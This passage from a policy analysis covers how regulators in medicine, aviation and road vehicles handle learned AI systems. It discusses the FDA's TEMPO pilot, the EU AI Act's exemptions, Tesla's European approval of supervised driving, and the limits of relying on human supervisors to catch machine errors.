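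Whether the policy covers an app depends heavily on how its claim is worded. The policy excludes an app that "helps treat an anxiety disorder", but it can cover one that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". A company could therefore take a conversational model built for therapy, limit its claims to relaxation, and argue that it no longer needs review. The product's behaviour would still have to match the claim, because the FDA looks at the user interface and functions as well as the advertising, and this is difficult with a model that answers whatever the user types.

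Regulators can also move the boundary in the developer's favour, as the FDA did for wearable sensors. In July 2025, it sent the fitness company WHOOP a warning letter for selling an unauthorised wristband feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP had called it a wellness feature. The 2026 guidance allows non-invasive estimates of blood pressure for wellness purposes if the product does not guide medical treatment, claim clinical accuracy or replace an authorised device. The manufacturer must validate any values that resemble clinical ones, but it can do the testing itself.

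Lawyers disagree about how much changed in January. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) argues that the documents add flexibility without overhauling the policies, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls them part of a significant shift. The four statutory conditions for decision support have not changed, which favours Honigman's reading. Still, the change could remove the need for a submission if a company's product gives one recommendation or estimates blood pressure.

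### What TEMPO waives and what it requires

Decision-support and wellness exemptions cover products that the FDA considers low-risk or outside its remit. In December 2025, FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) announced a pilot that goes further by letting companies offer products that are clearly medical devices before the FDA has authorised them. The TEMPO pilot works alongside ACCESS, a payment model in which Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays for measurable improvements in chronic disease.

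A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce several requirements:

- authorisation before sale;
- the rules for devices that are still under investigation;
- the usual rules on informed consent and ethics review in research;
- parts of the quality-system rules, according to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, although the agency generally expects a compliant system during the pilot.

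The FDA negotiates the terms with each manufacturer. It has said it will not enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation and the investigational rules for the companies it selects, but it does not promise every applicant relief from all of these requirements.

In return, the manufacturer must collect data on how patients fare, share it with the FDA and eventually apply for marketing authorisation. The FDA suggests that applicants submit evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan for reducing risks to patients, performance goals, a statistical plan and a timetable for the later application. They should also propose interim reports, for example every six months, on injuries, new risks and progress. The FDA generally expects participants to register and list their devices. Taking part does not guarantee that the later application will succeed.

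The pilot is also narrow. The device must not present a potential for serious risk, and patients must use it in outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. It must address one of a short list of conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The waiver covers only care within the ACCESS model, so a manufacturer would need ordinary authorisation to offer the same device elsewhere. The FDA expects to select up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

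Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that the FDA had selected four companies for its digital device pilot by 21 August 2026. Two of them, Cadence and Limbic, use generative AI, and they divide the work differently between the model and conventional software or clinicians.

Cadence's HypertensionOS helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure medication. Cadence (2026) says the software acts only when a patient meets predefined criteria and passes deterministic safety checks. By this description, conventional rules limit what the AI can do, as in UpDoc's insulin app.

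In Limbic's Unpacked, the model delivers more of the treatment. A voice agent conducts 20-minute cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by telephone with Medicare beneficiaries who have clinically significant depression or anxiety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees*. Limbic says that clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take over. The company planned to begin the service on 27 August 2026.

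Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. So the FDA looked at evidence before selecting the product, but its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of devices in the pilot for the uses in question. A generative device can therefore treat patients in a federal programme even though the FDA has not authorised any generative device.

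The FDA's published selection criteria do not favour Cadence's design over Limbic's. They concern risk, likely benefit, the plan for collecting data and the outcomes that ACCESS measures. The FDA may look more closely at the software when the companies apply for authorisation. Limbic could then struggle to name a predicate for a generative device. TEMPO postpones that problem and gives Limbic data to address it.

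### Test aircraft, advisory functions and drones

An aircraft normally needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. For research, the FAA can issue an experimental certificate without requiring the developer to show that the design meets the usual standards. The aircraft then cannot carry passengers or cargo for payment, and it generally has to stay away from densely populated areas. Developers can gather evidence this way, but they don't get a product to sell. In 2021, the US company Xwing flew an experimental Cessna 208 automatically from gate to gate with a safety pilot aboard.

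An advisory function can enter commercial service with light certification requirements. The network that Collins proposed for recommending cruising altitudes is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so it needs much less evidence than a level A function. If the network sent its altitude directly to the autopilot, engineers would have to repeat the hazard assessment and could assign it a stricter level.

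This depends on judging correctly how the pilot will respond, which Boeing failed to do for MCAS. After the two crashes, a US law passed in December 2020 required a review of assumptions about pilot response.

Small drones have the lightest rules. In the United States, a drone under 55 pounds can do commercial work without an airworthiness certificate if a licensed remote pilot follows the operating rules, which include keeping it in sight. Customers of the American company Skydio can fly its drones, which use neural networks to avoid obstacles, under these rules. The EU's "open" category needs no prior authorisation, but it excludes operations in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Besides the pilot, the drone's small size and the limits on where it flies reduce the harm it can do. Regulators ask for more when companies want to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Under rules the FAA proposed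 for such flights in August 2025, the manufacturer would declare that its drone meets accepted standards.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 divides into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that needs an outside assessment under product law. The second is AI for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits.

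Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
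- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A language model that turns job applications into a table might qualify under the first condition. If an employer uses the same model to rank the applicants, the model influences the decision and loses the exemption. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider makes the assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. The European Commission can change the conditions. The high-risk duties had not begun to apply by October 2026, so no provider had yet needed the exemption.

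The AI Act treats cars and aircraft separately. It lists their safety laws in a part of its annex where nearly all of the Act's direct duties do not apply. Instead, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. EASA's rulemaking on AI is one result. A driving network therefore does not need an AI Act assessment, but the car still needs type approval. Unlike the other routes, this one moves the examination to a specialist authority and does not depend on a human supervisor. Medical devices are in the other part of the annex, so both the AI Act and medical device law can apply to them.

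### How reliable is the person?

With a Level 2 car, decision-support software, an altitude adviser or a TEMPO device, the regulator relies on a person to stop the machine's errors from causing harm. The regulator therefore has less reason to ask how the machine produces its output, and can accept an end-to-end network on the same terms as a modular system. This reasoning is sound only if the person catches enough of the errors.

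It matters when a human supervisor can catch a mistake. A doctor who receives a recommendation can check it before anyone acts on it. A driver has to notice a mistake as it happens and correct it within seconds. Limbic's clinicians read about a session after the patient has heard everything the agent said, unless an alert brings them in sooner. The company did not explain in its announcement whether the software that raises the alerts is independent of the agent. If one model does both jobs, it could fail to recognise a crisis and so raise no alert.

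Better software can make drivers worse at supervising it. In an invented example, a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and the driver, who has learned to expect them, catches 99% of them. One mistake gets through every 10,000 miles. A new version makes a dangerous mistake only once every 10,000 miles, so the driver sees about one a year, stops expecting them and catches half. Now one gets through every 20,000 miles. The new version makes a hundredth as many dangerous mistakes, but half as many still get through. The 211 Autopilot crashes are real cases in which drivers had time to respond but did not respond adequately. We can't use them to work out how often drivers catch mistakes, because successful interventions rarely produce a crash report.

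Doctors have more time, but they also defer to machines. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. This was a laboratory test, and nobody's treatment depended on the answer.

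FDA takes account of this tendency, known as automation bias. It notes that people may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and that urgency makes both more likely. It therefore excludes time-critical software. This is sensible, but the Dratsch experiment suggests that automation bias can also be strong when the decision is not urgent.

Human supervision can still work well. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial compared the combined performance of people and software with existing practice. An exemption that only requires a person to be present involves no such measurement. European rules for Level 2 cars are somewhat better in this respect, because they test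 how the car responds when the driver stops paying attention.

Supporters of the lighter routes can also argue that full review often provides less evidence than people imagine. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 cleared AI devices, of which only three had been evaluated for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Under TEMPO, the FDA asks for outcome data from every participant, and an unsuccessful product could reach only a limited group of patients before the FDA noticed. The FDA argues that the pilot will help it understand how devices perform in real settings. A test before sale might also miss many of the things patients say to an open-ended therapy agent.

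The value of that learning depends on how the manufacturer collects the data. The FDA's notice asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not require a comparison group. Depression often improves without treatment, so a lower average depression score after two months would not show that the agent had helped. Patients who stop answering the telephone may also be the ones getting worse. If the FDA also waives the research rules on consent and ethics review, patients lose two protections that normally accompany this kind of data collection. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

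TEMPO is easier to defend than the US treatment of Level 2 driving. The pilot limits the number of participants and excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, and participants are expected to apply for authorisation at the end. Tesla faced no comparable limit on how many customers could use its software, and the people most exposed to an error include pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Tesla can learn from its customers' driving and correct faults quickly with software updates, but US rules do not make continued sales depend on what it learns.

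A developer that later wants to remove the human supervisor also needs new evidence. Miles driven under supervision measure the combined safety of the software and the driver, and therapy sessions reviewed by a clinician measure the combined safety of the agent and the clinician. To estimate how the software would perform alone, the developer has to record each intervention and work out what would have happened without it. Simulation can help for a car, since the developer can replay the scene without the driver's correction, but for a therapy session the developer would have to predict how a patient would have responded to advice that a clinician stopped.

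## Have certification rules slowed the move to end-to-end planning?

A company might hold back an end-to-end planner because an authority will not approve it, or because the planner does not yet drive well enough. Comparing places with different rules for the same technology can separate these causes. If certification is slowing the move, the same software should arrive later or in a more modular form where approval is stricter.

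The rules could also lead a developer to keep an end-to-end planner unchanged but sell it as driver assistance, so that a human stays responsible, or add limits and checks around it.

The United States, Europe and China offer a rough comparison. American manufacturers certify their own cars, while European authorities approve driving software before it goes on sale. China's government must approve a new car model before it is sold, but it let carmakers release city-driving assistance before it had a mandatory performance standard for such software.

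### What companies have put on the road

Companies say much more in their marketing than in technical papers, especially about checks, so parts of this comparison are thin.

| Company | How planning works | Checks around the planner | Human supervision | On public roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network from camera images to driving commands | Driver monitoring; little published about software checks | A driver in customers' cars; some taxis in Texas have run without one | US from 2024, a partial version in China from 2025, the Netherlands from 2026 |
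| Wayve | One jointly trained network | Little published | A safety driver in tests; a driver in the cars Nissan plans to sell from its 2027 fiscal year | Tests in Britain since 2019 |
| Waymo | Jointly trained components with explicit objects and road layouts | A separate layer, itself AI-based, tests each trajectory | Nobody in the driver's seat | Driverless public service in the US since 2020 |
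| Mobileye | Separate parts, some learned and some designed by hand | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules and overlapping sensing systems | A driver in customers' cars | China since 2021 |
| Li Auto | An end-to-end network, plus a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes | Little published | A driver | China since 2024 |
| XPeng and Huawei | Linked networks for perception and planning, marketed as end-to-end | Huawei describes a separate safety network | A driver | China since 2024 |

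US federal law does not regulate the architecture of driving software, and Waymo and Tesla have chosen different designs under it. Waymo kept explicit intermediate outputs and a separate checking layer although no federal certification rule required them, so certification cannot be the only reason companies keep such structure.

In all three regions, every system in the table that customers can buy needs a supervising driver. Certification does not easily explain this where approval requirements are light. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, Texas did not yet require a permit for driverless cars, but Tesla still put an employee in the front passenger seat. It began taking these employees out of some cars in January 2026. Tesla seems to have wanted more evidence, or more protection, than the state required.

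China also shows that a large market can adopt learned planning quickly when a driver remains in charge. *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026) reports a government figure that 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 had combined driver assistance (Level 2). The figure includes simple lane-keeping systems, so it does not give the share with end-to-end planners.

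### What the approval rules say about architecture

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. It came into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Its core requirements concern behaviour. For example, if a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

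v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 m/s², and 0.35 seconds is an allowance for delay. At a difference of 12 m/s, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

A planner of any design can pass this test if it brakes in time. The manufacturer must also give the authority a diagram of the system's units and the signals between them, but it can treat a combination of components as one unit. A computer running one large network could therefore appear as a single box. A European Commission (2021) draft of the EU rules for fully automated vehicles similarly asked for a description of the functional architecture and a block diagram. Both texts require a description of the design but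 do not prescribe a particular one.

Europe approved an unsupervised system under Regulation 157 before the United States had one on sale. In December 2021, the German authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has lidar and duplicate braking and steering systems, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Nevada accepted it in January 2023. European approval has therefore delayed some kinds of automation more than others, since this system with a bounded operating domain was approved early while software meant for nearly any road took much longer.

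Supervised systems like Tesla's fall under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), written by the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and in force since 22 September 2024. It covers system validation, monitoring in use, software identification and changes to the vehicle. Before 2024, an older steering regulation largely limited driver assistance to tasks such as lane keeping, so a car that chose its own turns in a city had no ordinary route to approval.

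Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for technology that existing rules do not fit. The manufacturer must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules and show by tests that it is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other countries accept it. The European Commission decides, after a vote of the member states, whether the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. Ford has used Article 39 for hands-free motorway driving.

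In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems that do not need a supervising driver. One is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States, China and Japan helped to write. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency report, said the rules would take effect in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185.

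The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, which reproduces the forum's session reports. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Professor Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach "technology neutral".

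Neutrally worded rules can still favour some designs. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for example through fallback operation, redundancy or diversity of systems. This would be difficult to meet with a single network alone, but its developer can meet it by adding a second system outside the network. The amendment therefore encourages developers to add external checks without pushing them to split the planner into modules.

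### How Tesla got its system approved in Europe

Tesla applied through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which can grant type approvals for use across the EU. In November 2025, Tesla's European account posted on X that the company had to comply with Regulation 171 and obtain Article 39 exemptions for behaviour the regulation did not yet cover, such as hands-free lane changes that the car starts itself. It complained that some rules were outdated and that following them would make the system unsafe. It also told customers to expect Dutch approval in February 2026. RDW responded publicly to such announcements and granted the approval on 10 April.

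RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW made over 1,000 test runs of its own, totalling more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and compared test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system. Its data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, along with over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers aboard.

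In its two public explanations, RDW discusses behaviour, data and driver monitoring, but does not say whether the software is one network or many. RDW warns that the European and American versions have different software and functions and cannot be compared one-to-one, so the two networks may differ. But neither explanation indicates that Tesla had to divide its planner.

Whether the evidence was good enough remained in dispute after the approval. In June, NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and pointed to its own tests. RDW also changed its description of the system, from "safer than" other driver assistance systems in April to "at least as safe"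 in June.

RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. That is far less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a comparison with human drivers, and these cars had drivers supervising them. RDW has required Tesla to submit safety reports every month instead of the usual once a year.

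Other governments accepted the Dutch approval one at a time. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), an article in an enthusiasts' magazine, reports a total of twelve EU countries by 19 November 2026, when Italy joined. Together they have 28.6% of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

Objections centred on speeding and driver attention. The software let drivers set a speed above the legal limit, and Sweden's transport administration wanted that feature removed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. Germany's transport ministry objected to the name "Full Self-Driving". *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cut the maximum excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, a change that RDW approved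 in early November. In a 50 km/h zone, the highest setting fell from 75 to 55 km/h. Shortly before the next meeting, the Commission confirmed that it wanted further safety changes, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026).

The member states' committee discussed the application in June and October without voting. It postponed its next discussion from 1 to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, described a vote at that meeting as possible but not certain. Germany has said it supports EU approval, but even with Germany, the supporting countries would have only 47.1% of the EU's population. If France voted against, they would need the support of countries with almost half of the remaining population. TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, whereas Tesla Mag reports that the French government has not made its position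 public.

According to the Danish road authority, if the EU rejects the application, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it. Tesla would then have reached customers in twelve countries and lost them because of a rule, which would be stronger evidence of a regulatory effect than the delay so far.

### How much of the delay came from the rules?

Tesla's end-to-end software reached US customers widely in March 2024 and Dutch customers about 25 months later, in April 2026. Part of this gap was unrelated to approval, because Tesla also had to adapt the software to European signs, trams and cycle lanes and collect European driving data.

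A comparison with Australia gives a lower estimate of how much of Tesla's delay in Europe was due to approval. According to techAU's *Tesla's FSD Supervised approved in Netherlands*, Tesla released the supervised system in Australia in September 2025, seven months before the Dutch approval. If adapting the software to Europe took about as long as adapting it to Australia, where traffic drives on the left, approval accounts for roughly seven months of the delay. If Tesla could have adapted it to Europe sooner, approval accounts for more. These bounds are rough because Tesla also chose which markets to work on first.

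South Korea offers a cleaner comparison. Tesla introduced the system there in November 2025, but only on cars built in the United States, which a trade agreement lets into Korea under US safety standards. The Model 3 and Model Y came from Tesla's Chinese factory and had to meet Korean standards, which are closer to Europe's. The company, roads and month were the same for both groups of cars, but the rules differed. Some of the models also had different hardware, but the legal distinction depended on where the cars were built. This is good evidence that approval rules can delay a supervised end-to-end system.

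Data law can slow a learned planner even where safety certification does not. Tesla released a partial version of its driving system in China in February 2025, more than a year before its Dutch approval. But Chinese restrictions on exporting data kept the company from training in the United States on video from its cars in China, and Elon Musk said it had used videos of Chinese streets from the internet instead. Such restrictions have more effect on end-to-end systems, which depend on large quantities of recorded driving.

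XPeng shows the same European pattern as Tesla. It sells cars in Europe, but by the end of 2025 it had offered its city-driving assistance only in China. XPeng is a newcomer with few European customers, so it also had less commercial reason to adapt the software.

European approval may burden an end-to-end developer more after launch than before it. TechCentral.ie reports that an authority tests every update before drivers receive it and can refuse it. A company that retrains its whole planner several times a year would therefore need approval again each time.

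### Mobileye's case for separate parts

Companies also disagree about whether an end-to-end planner is the better design, and their arguments would matter even if no regulator existed.

Mobileye's oldest argument concerns data. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua showed that there are problems in which an end-to-end learner needs exponentially more examples than a system divided into meaningful parts. Suppose, for illustration, that the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the scene and that no simpler pattern connects them. A learner that sees only the final action may need an example of each of the

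2¹⁰ = 1,024

combinations. A developer who trains a detector for each fact needs examples of only 20 values, and can write the rule that combines them. With 20 facts, the comparison is more than a million against 40.

In a 2024 essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argued that a network trained to copy people learns what they usually do. It can therefore pick up common mistakes, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign, and miss correct behaviour that is rare, so the developer has to sort the good examples from the bad. In their view, this sorting brings back the hand-written code that end-to-end learning was supposed to remove, in the form of rules for selecting data.

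Mobileye also argues that one learned system is unlikely to become reliable enough alone, so it combines overlapping systems in a "primary, guardian and fallback" arrangement. The primary system estimates, for example, where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is plausible. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's estimate instead. This resembles a runtime monitor, but Mobileye presents it as a way to make the car fail less often, regardless of certification.

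Tesla replies that nobody can write the list of facts. Elluswamy described a narrow road with a large puddle in the car's lane. Driving through the puddle is unpleasant, and driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which is reasonable if the driver can see that it is clear. A programmer would have to score each option and do the same for countless similar choices. He also described chickens crossing a road, which a car should wait for, and geese standing in one, which it should go around. It is hard to specify what perception should report so that a separate planner would handle the two cases differently.

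He also had practical reasons. A single network takes about the same time to compute every answer, while a pipeline's computing time can depend on how busy the scene is. Tesla can still get readable outputs from its network, such as a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, to help with debugging.

An earlier Wayve paper, *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), makes a similar case. It argues that the industry was still building on choices from the DARPA races, and that a car which learns to drive from data should adapt to new places more easily than one that depends on hand-designed interfaces and detailed maps.

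The dispute depends on whether the important facts about a scene can be listed. Mobileye's mathematics holds for problems that divide neatly into parts, but it does not show that city driving is one of them. Some situations do divide badly, as Tesla's examples show, but a network trained on them may still be wrong too often to drive without supervision. Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. Tesla can collect video from millions of customers' cars, and Mobileye sells components and mapping to many carmakers.

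### Explanations that do not involve a regulator

The strongest rival explanation is that end-to-end planners did not perform well enough. NVIDIA's network steered a car from camera images in 2016, but Tesla did not ship an end-to-end system until 2024. Research from those years gives technical reasons for the wait. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal and two colleagues at Waymo trained a planner on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The planner received a processed overhead view of the scene, so it did not have to interpret camera images, but plain imitation still failed in complex situations. They improved the planner by adding artificial mistakes to the training data and penalising collisions.

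Certification rules don't apply in simulators, which makes simulators a useful test. In a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, the winning entry relied mainly on hand-written rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the planner, which generated 15 paths along the lane at different speeds and offsets, simulated each, scored them for safety and progress, and chose the best. Learned planners did worse when they had to control the simulated car. Later learned planners caught up, which is consistent with companies adopting learned planning as it improved.

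Computing requirements also mattered. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo paper, describes an end-to-end driving model built on Google's Gemini. The paper acknowledges that the model could handle only a few image frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Tsinghua University and Li Auto paired a slow vision-language model with a conventional pipeline for technical reasons. The large model was poor at judging space and needed too much computing power to drive the car alone.

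Liability is harder to separate from certification, since both make a company want evidence that it can explain to outsiders. Liability also affects companies in the United States. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, even though a driver had been in charge, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. A driver's legal responsibility reduces the company's liability but doesn't remove it. This could explain why Tesla sells a supervised product in states that would allow more, and why it was cautious in Austin.

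Modular designs are easier to debug, which gives companies a reason to use them even without certification rules. Tesla preferred modules for that reason until other problems became more pressing. This reason partly overlaps with certification, because the logs and intermediate outputs that help engineers find faults also help assessors.

Together, these explanations account for most of the wait before 2024. They explain much less about why a system already in use in America and Australia was unavailable in Europe, or why Tesla could release it on some cars in Korea but not others.

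### A learned pilot on the X-62A

In aviation, the gap between what has flown and what an authority has certified is wider. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, under a DARPA programme. In September 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

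Between those dates, the team flew 21 test flights and made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Under DO-178C, the developer would have had to update the requirements, traces and tests for each change before the aircraft could return to service. The X-62A team could move faster because safety pilots aboard were ready to take control and the aircraft itself limited what the agents could do. DARPA reported that the pilots did not have to switch off the agents during the dogfights.

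Civil authorities have certified automation that plans a flight, but it uses conventional software. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA certified in May 2020, can choose an airport, plan a route around weather and terrain, and land the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. The draft standard for learned software covers software only up to level C and excludes reinforcement learning. A learned planner with sole control of a passenger aircraft would therefore have no settled route to approval, even if it flew well.

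The two cases differ in more than their rules, so the contrast between them may overstate the effect of regulation. The Air Force accepted a risk to trained test pilots in restricted airspace. An airline would have to show that catastrophic failures are extremely rare, and the X-62A's 21 flights are almost no evidence of that. Even 21 flawless flights would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight. Airlines also have less need for a learned planner, because conventional autopilots already fly airliners well for most of a journey, whereas a dogfight rewards quick manoeuvres that are hard to program. The X-62A flights show that a learned planner can fly a real aircraft under supervision, but not how widely airlines would use such planners if the rules were looser.

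### How much confidence the evidence allows

There is good evidence that European approval rules delayed Tesla's supervised system, probably by between several months and two years. Most of that evidence comes from one company, but the Korean case supports the same conclusion, and RDW confirms that examination alone took more than 18 months.

We can be moderately confident that certification rules push developers to put learned planners in products that require human supervision. Supervision makes approval easier almost everywhere, and developers do rely on it. But they also use it where the law doesn't require it, so liability and unfinished technology must be part of the reason.

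Limits placed around the network are easier to attribute to certification rules. Tesla changed the name and maximum speed of its European product while governments were considering it, and RDW cites strict driver monitoring as a reason for approving it. Aviation guidance encourages runtime monitors, which are a more extensive response of the same kind.

There is little evidence that certification has made driving planners more modular. None of the UN regulations requires a planner to have separate parts, and a system that Tesla describes as end-to-end has passed a European examination. However, RDW keeps commercially sensitive parts of its files confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that its examiners asked for particular internal outputs or checks. The rules may also have influenced companies that never applied, because an engineer who expects trouble with an assessor can choose a modular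 design years earlier, and that decision would not appear in an approval record.

Regulation 185 could provide a better test from 2027, because it will apply to cars without a supervising driver. Manufacturers will have to argue in a safety case that the software is safe without human supervision. If authorities accept such cases for modular planners but repeatedly reject them for end-to-end planners that drive equally well, there would be evidence, which is now lacking, that the rules hold back end-to-end planners because of their architecture.

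## Can a stated intended purpose bound a general-purpose agent?

Regulators could judge Tesla's driving software without prescribing its architecture because they knew it was meant to drive a car on public roads under a driver's supervision. A general-purpose agent has no fixed job, so its developer has to describe one. In medical device law and the EU's AI Act, this description is the product's intended purpose. It determines whether a safety rule applies, which hazards the developer must analyse, which people the tests must represent, and what counts as misuse. If the description is too vague, all of these will be unclear too.

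### Where each set of rules draws the boundary

| Regime | What the maker declares | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Intended use | Labelling, advertising and statements, plus the product's design and how the maker distributes it |
| EU medical devices | Intended purpose | Label, instructions, promotional material, statements and clinical evaluation |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use | Instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation |
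| Driverless cars | Operating domain | Measurable conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather |
| Aircraft | Approved kinds of operation and operating limits | Measurable conditions, such as weight, speed, altitude and icing |

EU medical device law relies heavily on what the manufacturer states. In *Brain Products* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment that records electrical activity in the brain is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

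American regulators can look beyond the stated purpose. Section 801.4 of the US device regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from a product's design, and can consider whether a company knowingly offers the product for a purpose it does not advertise. However, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device for something new does not by itself make that an intended use.

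The AI Act defines intended purpose much as EU device law does, but it also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. These providers therefore can't ignore a likely use by leaving it out of the instructions.

An operating domain is easier to enforce than an intended purpose because a vehicle can measure most of the relevant conditions. Mercedes-Benz could limit Drive Pilot to motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h because the car can detect its own speed and location. An agent cannot measure the purpose of a request, because people with different purposes can use the same words. A patient, a nurse, a novelist and someone planning to harm herself could all ask, "How much insulin is too much?"

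### Software that only adjusts insulin

An app's intended purpose might be to calculate the next daily insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, using a rule their clinician has chosen. This description is enough for the developer to begin every step. The app calculates a patient's treatment, so it is a medical device in the United States and the EU. The worst hazard is a dose that lowers blood sugar dangerously. Possible causes include a mistyped reading, confusion between two types of insulin, and a patient taking the same dose twice.

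The description also defines the test population. The developer needs to test the app with adults who have type 2 diabetes and take insulin, including older people and people with poor eyesight, but not with children. It can test the calculation itself exhaustively. If the app uses an average glucose reading between 40 and 400 in whole numbers, a current dose of 1 to 100 units and one of five rules, there are

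361 × 100 × 5 = 180,500

possible cases, and a computer can check them all.

Misuses are also fairly easy to list. A parent might use the app for a child, or a patient might enter a reading taken after a meal as a fasting one. The developer can make the app ask about age and meals before it calculates a dose. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* also requires the developer to write directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes.

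### The same steps for an agent

Suppose a company offers an agent that can read medical records, search the web, send messages and place orders. The company declares that the agent helps people manage everyday health tasks.

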